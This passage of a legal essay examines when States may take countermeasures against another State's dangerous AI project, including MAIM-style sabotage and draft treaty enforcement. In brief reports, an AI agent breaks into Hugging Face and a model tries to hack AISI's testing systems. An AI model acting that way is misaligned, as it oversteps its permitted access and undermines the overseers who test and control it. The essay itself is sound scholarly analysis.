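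The main drawback of banning conduct is that a limit on computing power would make a State responsible for permitting even a large but harmless model. MIRI accepts that its approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. The limit might also miss dangerous models, because better methods could let developers train them with less computing power. The parties would then have to keep lowering the limit. A State that permitted a dangerous model just below it would not have breached the ban, though it might still have breached a general duty of care.

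### What States have said

The first official reactions to the OpenAI hack did not address responsibility between States. Al Jazeera reported that AISI disclosed a separate case, in which a model tried to hack the institute's testing systems. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the US Congress, called for mandatory independent testing and international cooperation. He was speaking as a legislator, not for the United States, and he wanted new rules but did not claim that anyone had broken an existing international one.

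Governments have said more about protecting their own AI from others. Kurosaki discusses a joint statement of June 2026 in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warn that advanced models will transform cyber attack and defence within "months, not years". The agencies do not address the legal basis for responding when another State attacks AI systems. An American executive order from the same month directs federal agencies to prioritise defending AI systems as critical infrastructure. The 24 signatories of a declaration called Pax Silica promise to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". In these texts, governments treat AI mainly as an asset that foreigners may steal or damage, and hardly at all as a hazard that a State must contain to protect its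 neighbours.

No government calls a foreign AI project unlawful in these statements, though some may have gone further in private or later. Their silence does not show that they think such projects are lawful. The known victims were mostly private companies, and Hugging Face's chief executive said his company would not take legal action. Much of the legal debate in the United States was about domestic liability. eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who wrote that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now". A government with its own AI companies also has a reason to keep quiet, because any standard it applied to another State's projects would apply to its own.

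## What other States may do before a breach

Suppose that State B, whose power grid fails on 15 July 2028 in the worked example, hears in early March what the company's engineers told State A in February. A's national airline flies to B's capital every day under a treaty between the two countries, and on 20 March B suspends those flights until A stops the project. The suspension may be a lawful countermeasure if A has already breached a duty it owes to B, but otherwise B has broken the treaty.

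### The need for a prior wrong

Under Article 49 of the Articles on State Responsibility, an injured State may take countermeasures only against a State responsible for an internationally wrongful act, and only to make that State end the wrong or repair it. The International Law Commission called the prior wrong "a fundamental prerequisite" and quoted the Danube judgment of 1997, in which the International Court of Justice required "a previous international wrongful act of another State". The Court also required the injured State to ask the other State to stop or make amends before taking countermeasures, and to keep them in proportion to the injury.

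The evidence that States accept this rule is better than Ago's evidence for the event requirement. Before the 1930 conference at The Hague, every government that commented on reprisals, the older name for countermeasures, considered a prior wrongful act indispensable. GCSP (2024), a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, calls countermeasures one of the most controversial parts of the Commission's work, but it includes a prior wrongful act in what it describes as the term's widely understood meaning.

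A State's sincere belief that another State is in breach does not make its countermeasures lawful. In a 1978 arbitration about air services between the United States and France, the tribunal wrote that a State may respond when, "in one State's view", another has violated an obligation. But the Commission pointed out that the tribunal went on to find an actual breach by France and so never had to excuse a mistake. The Commission wrote that a State that takes countermeasures "acts at its peril". *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (Dias 2024) mentions suggestions that good faith might reduce a mistaken State's responsibility, but the countermeasure would still be unlawful.

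The State that takes the measure also has to prove its case. According to the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, the standard of proof is unsettled, but courts tend to look for "clear and convincing evidence". In March 2028 B would find this difficult, because A holds the records of what its ministers knew and did.

If B has acted too early, it must restore the flights and compensate A for the loss, and A may take countermeasures against B. Even if A's breach began on the day of the power cut in July, B could at most justify the suspension from then on, and only after making a proper demand. It would still be responsible for the previous four months or so.

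### Limits on purpose, size and duration

A countermeasure must not involve force or punish the other State. It must be temporary, proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured State must normally announce it and offer to negotiate. The injured State may skip these steps in an emergency, for example to freeze assets before their owner withdraws them, but even then the other State must already have committed a wrongful act.

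Proportionality is hard to judge before anyone has suffered harm. As Deeks explains in the 2020 essay *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures*, it depends on the injury and on the importance of the rights at stake. On 20 March, the only injury B can point to is its exposure to a danger. B could argue that the safety of its hospitals matters a great deal, but a court might well find that stopping every flight was disproportionate.

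B must also be an "injured State". According to Chatham House, B qualifies if A owed the duty to B individually, if the breach specially affects B, or if the breach radically changes the position of a whole group of States. If the engineers had tested the model on the control software that B's grid uses, B could argue that the danger specially affected it. If the model can attack almost any grid, B is in the same position as dozens of other countries, but it could still argue that A owes each State individually a duty not to let A's territory be used against that State's rights.

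If that argument fails, B may be able to demand that A end the breach without being entitled to take countermeasures. Article 48 lets States that are not injured hold another State responsible for breaching a duty owed to a group of States or to the international community. The International Law Commission left open whether they may also take countermeasures, and called the practice "embryonic". Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, notes that Russia's aggression against Ukraine has made the question pressing again. Estonia said in 2019 that States which are not directly injured may take countermeasures to support a victim of cyber operations. Dias finds growing support for countermeasures in the general interest, but not yet enough evidence of a right to take them. On the view that carelessness is already a breach, other States therefore have a claim earlier, but may not have the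 right to enforce it through countermeasures.

### The suspended flights under each view

On Ago's view, B has acted almost four months too early, because A will breach its duty only when the grid fails.

If a failure of care is itself the breach, A has probably been in breach since some day in late February or March, and B's measure may be lawful. But B cannot be sure when the breach began, because a court might later decide that A's reasonable time to react had not run out by 20 March. B would be safer if it first sent A the test result, asked what A intended to do and waited for an answer. B has to make a demand anyway, and once A had received the result, it could no longer say that it didn't know of the danger. B's case would be much stronger by 1 April, when the model is released.

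On the third view, B should look for a specific duty that A has missed. Suppose a treaty had required A to report the training run by October 2027, and A had not done so. The breach would have a clear date, long before the flights stopped. But B could use countermeasures only to make A file the report, not to make A shut down a project that the treaty allowed. Stopping all flights over a late report would probably also be disproportionate.

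### Sabotage before a rival succeeds

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that MIRI criticised for its unclear lines, would have States act earlier still. Its name alludes to the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that no great power would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that capable States would probably threaten to sabotage any AI project that they saw as an imminent threat to their survival.

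Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, distinguishes the prediction that States will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China feels threatened. He puts the chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power at about 70 per cent. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it delays the American project by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60 per cent chance that the United States backs down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent.

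These are claims about strategy. To defend such sabotage as a countermeasure, a State would need to show that its rival had already committed an internationally wrongful act, and getting ahead in AI is not one. This holds on all three views about timing. A State that supervises its AI companies with great care has not breached its duty to prevent, even if it hopes to use their AI to dominate the world.

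The case is different if the threatened State fears that the AI will escape control. Delaney includes this fear, since a system that nobody controls could disempower both countries. A government that ignored strong evidence of that danger might breach a duty of care, if such a duty extends to AI. Other States could then press it to supervise the project properly. Once it did, they would have to stop and could not keep obstructing the project merely to prevent their rival from winning.

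Lawyers disagree about whether an injured State may interfere with the project itself or only put pressure on the government responsible for it. Article 49 allows measures to "induce" compliance. Dias thinks this can include direct action, which is sometimes the only way to end a breach. Even if she is right, the action must not amount to a use of force and must be reversible where possible, so destroying a data centre would not qualify.

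Delaney shares MIRI's worry about unclear lines, but adds that uncertainty may deter, because a government that doesn't know where the line is may keep well away from it. Vagueness may be good strategy, but a State that relies on countermeasures has to show afterwards that its rival had already crossed a legal line when the State acted.

States could agree on a different rule among themselves, since the Commission's rules on countermeasures give way to special ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's researchers, provides for "Protective Actions" against States that try to build superintelligence, including narrowly limited military action as a last resort. The drafters explain that such agreements often leave enforcement implicit, but that spelling it out strengthens deterrence and allows safeguards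 against misuse. A State that did not join would not have consented to these actions, and the United Nations Charter's ban on force would still protect it.

### The Lieber Institute analysis

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, ask whether the United States could lawfully use cyber operations against the data that China needs for its AI research. They raise the question in a post in the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the United States military academy, and stress that they are not recommending such operations.

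They first look for a prior wrong by China and mostly find none. They consider it extremely unlikely that developing AI would amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not claim self-defence. In most cases, it also would not be a prohibited intervention, meaning coercion of another State in matters that State is entitled to decide for itself. If it were, they write, that would "perhaps open the door" to countermeasures.

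They then argue that some operations need no such justification, because no rule makes cyber sabotage wrongful in itself, just as none forbids espionage as such. In their view, an operation that stays below the level of force and does not coerce China would break no rule, so the United States would not have to show that China had done anything wrong. *"Attacking" Big Data* (Corn and Jensen 2023), the book chapter on which the post is based, reaches the same conclusion after also reviewing sovereignty, countermeasures and necessity.

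This avoids the prior-wrong condition without weakening it, but only if the operation neither violates sovereignty nor amounts to coercion, and both points are disputed. France and the African Union take a strict view of sovereignty and would call the operation unlawful from the start. Corn and Jensen accept that an operation can be coercive if it is meant to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative, and choosing whether to develop AI looks like such a prerogative. Under their test, an operation that only caused a nuisance might not be coercive, but one that stopped the programme probably would be.

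The post's conclusions about China's conduct concern force and intervention, not a failure to prevent harm. If China owed other States a duty of care and neglected a specific danger from one of its AI projects, it might still have committed a prior wrong. Whether that wrong existed before the danger caused harm would depend on which view of Article 14(3) is correct.

### Countermeasures against an imminent breach

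Some scholars want to relax the requirement of a prior wrong. In *The Use of Force and Cyber Countermeasures*, Corn and Jensen (2018) argue that several limits on countermeasures, including the ban on anticipatory ones, are unrealistic for cyber operations. Their main argument is that the law constrains self-defence far less than countermeasures. They think the strict limits on countermeasures tempt a State to exaggerate how serious a hostile act is so that it can respond with force. A right to take milder measures sooner could therefore reduce violence.

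Deeks reports a related argument that States should be able to take countermeasures before a cyber operation begins, because it may be over before the victim can respond. Most States accept that they may defend themselves against an imminent armed attack, and the argument would similarly allow a lesser measure against an imminent lesser wrong. But as of 2020, Deeks knew of no State that had openly claimed such a right. The Tallinn Manual rejects it because countermeasures are meant to make a State stop a wrong it has already begun.

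Dias also rejects it, arguing that the wrongful act must actually have occurred. The Czech Republic's published position on cyberspace describes countermeasures as a response to an "ongoing" wrongful act. Other governments would resist any relaxation even more strongly. Brazil, China and Cuba have objected to any countermeasures in cyberspace, and China has warned that they increase the risk of confrontation.

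Secret operations are unlikely to change the rule. Deeks thought that practice might come to show that States will not wait for an adversary to complete a wrong against them before responding. But custom also requires States to believe that they are acting lawfully. Kurosaki, writing about cyber intrusions, cites the ICJ's explanation that States weaken a rule when they claim a right to act against it, not when they break it and deny having done so.

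Countermeasures taken before a breach could also be abused. A State that takes countermeasures already decides for itself whether another State has broken the law. If it could act on a prediction, the other State could hardly prove that it would have complied. During the drafting of the Articles, some developing countries complained that countermeasures favour powerful States over weak ones, and allowing them before a breach would make that worse.

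Dias's one qualification is that a victim State need not wait for the next cyber operation before responding if the operations follow each other so closely that they form a single wrongful act. She would consider whether the same State is behind them and how closely they are linked in time and cause. This helps a State only once the series has begun.

Much of this debate may be unnecessary for duties to prevent. If a failure of care is already a breach, B does not need an anticipatory countermeasure in March 2028, because it is responding to A's present neglect rather than to future harm. B would need the new right only on Ago's view, and even then it might not help. In March nobody knows who will misuse the model, or when, so B could not easily show that the breach was imminent.

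### Measures that need no breach

At any time, B can protest to A, ask for information and propose consultations. A may refuse to answer unless another rule obliges it to, but the request can still serve as evidence later. In the Bosnian case the Court relied on what Belgrade knew or should have known, and a dated letter from B describing the model's abilities would be good evidence of what A knew.

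B may also take unfriendly measures that break no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. The International Law Commission gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contacts and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples. Which measures qualify depends on what B has promised A. If there were no air treaty, B could stop the flights on 20 March without waiting for a breach. It could refuse to sell A advanced chips unless a trade agreement prohibited this, and even then the agreement might contain an exception for national security, as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade does. The Czech Republic notes that several States can act together, provided none of them has a duty to refrain. Kurosaki calls such measures "lawful but often inadequate", but a group of States that controlled the supply of chips could put far more pressure on A than B could by stopping a few flights.

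If A has consented to the Court's jurisdiction, in a treaty or a general declaration, B can ask for provisional measures without first proving a breach, as Bosnia and The Gambia did. The model's measured ability to disable power grids would help B show an urgent risk. B would find it harder to show that the right it claims is plausible, because no court appears to have recognised a right to be protected from another State's AI projects.

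Necessity is a separate ground with its own strict conditions. A State may sometimes invoke it to excuse an otherwise unlawful act if that act is the State's only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril.

The United Nations Security Council can act without finding that anyone has broken the law. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it need only determine that there is a threat to the peace before ordering economic measures or authorising force. It could therefore respond to A's project in February 2028, regardless of when A's breach begins. But any of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, including the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based.
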